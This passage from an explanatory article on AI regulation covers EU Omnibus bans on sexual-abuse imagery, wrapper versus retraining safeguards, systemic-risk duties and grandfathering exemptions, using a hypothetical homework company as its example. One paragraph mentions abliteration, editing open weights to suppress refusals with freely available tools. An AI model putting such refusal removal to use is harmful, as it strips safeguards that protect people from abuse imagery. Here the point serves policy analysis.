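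No audit threshold would protect the homework company from a government ban on Chinese models. If the company used a Chinese model, it would have to switch to another open-weight model and repeat its fine-tune. If it couldn't find a suitable one, it would have to rent a closed model at about two and a half times what it pays for GPUs.

### Whether a wrapper is enough

None of these laws requires a developer to retrain its model whenever a safety problem appears. The American laws let the developer choose the method. Illinois, for example, requires a large frontier developer's published plan to cover its "mitigations", according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These could be further training, a filter or both.

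The EU is more specific in one area. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't meant for this but could foreseeably do it, the provider may sell it only with reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus's examples include changes to the model, such as data cleaning and refusal training, and wrappers, such as prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection.

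The ban applies to companies of every size. If the homework company let its chatbot draw pictures, it could probably comply by adding a filter. The filter would have to be in line with the state of the art, and the company would need evidence that it prevented the banned images or made them sufficiently unlikely.

A filter may not be enough for a developer that releases its weights. The safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them that don't need "significant technical modification", and anyone who runs the model can leave out the filter. Refusal training takes more effort to remove. But free tools can automate most of abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress refusals, so it is unclear whether this counts as a significant modification.

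For high-risk products, the accuracy and human oversight requirements apply to the whole system, so a wrapper can help meet them, though not the training data requirement. If a regulator decided that the quality criteria covered an open-weight model's pretraining data, fine-tuning wouldn't be enough either, and the homework company would need the original developer's records or a different base model.

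Adding a wrapper also doesn't exempt a very capable model from the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission doesn't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason for exemption. The provider can still count them towards its duty to reduce the risks.

The Omnibus may discourage some companies from making their products safer. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new duties apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. A large safety fine-tune or a new filter might count as a significant change. If the homework company were already marking essays for private schools before the duties applied, it could avoid the cost of compliance by leaving a known fault unfixed. Regulators could remove this incentive by making clear that a change made only to improve safety doesn't end the exemption.
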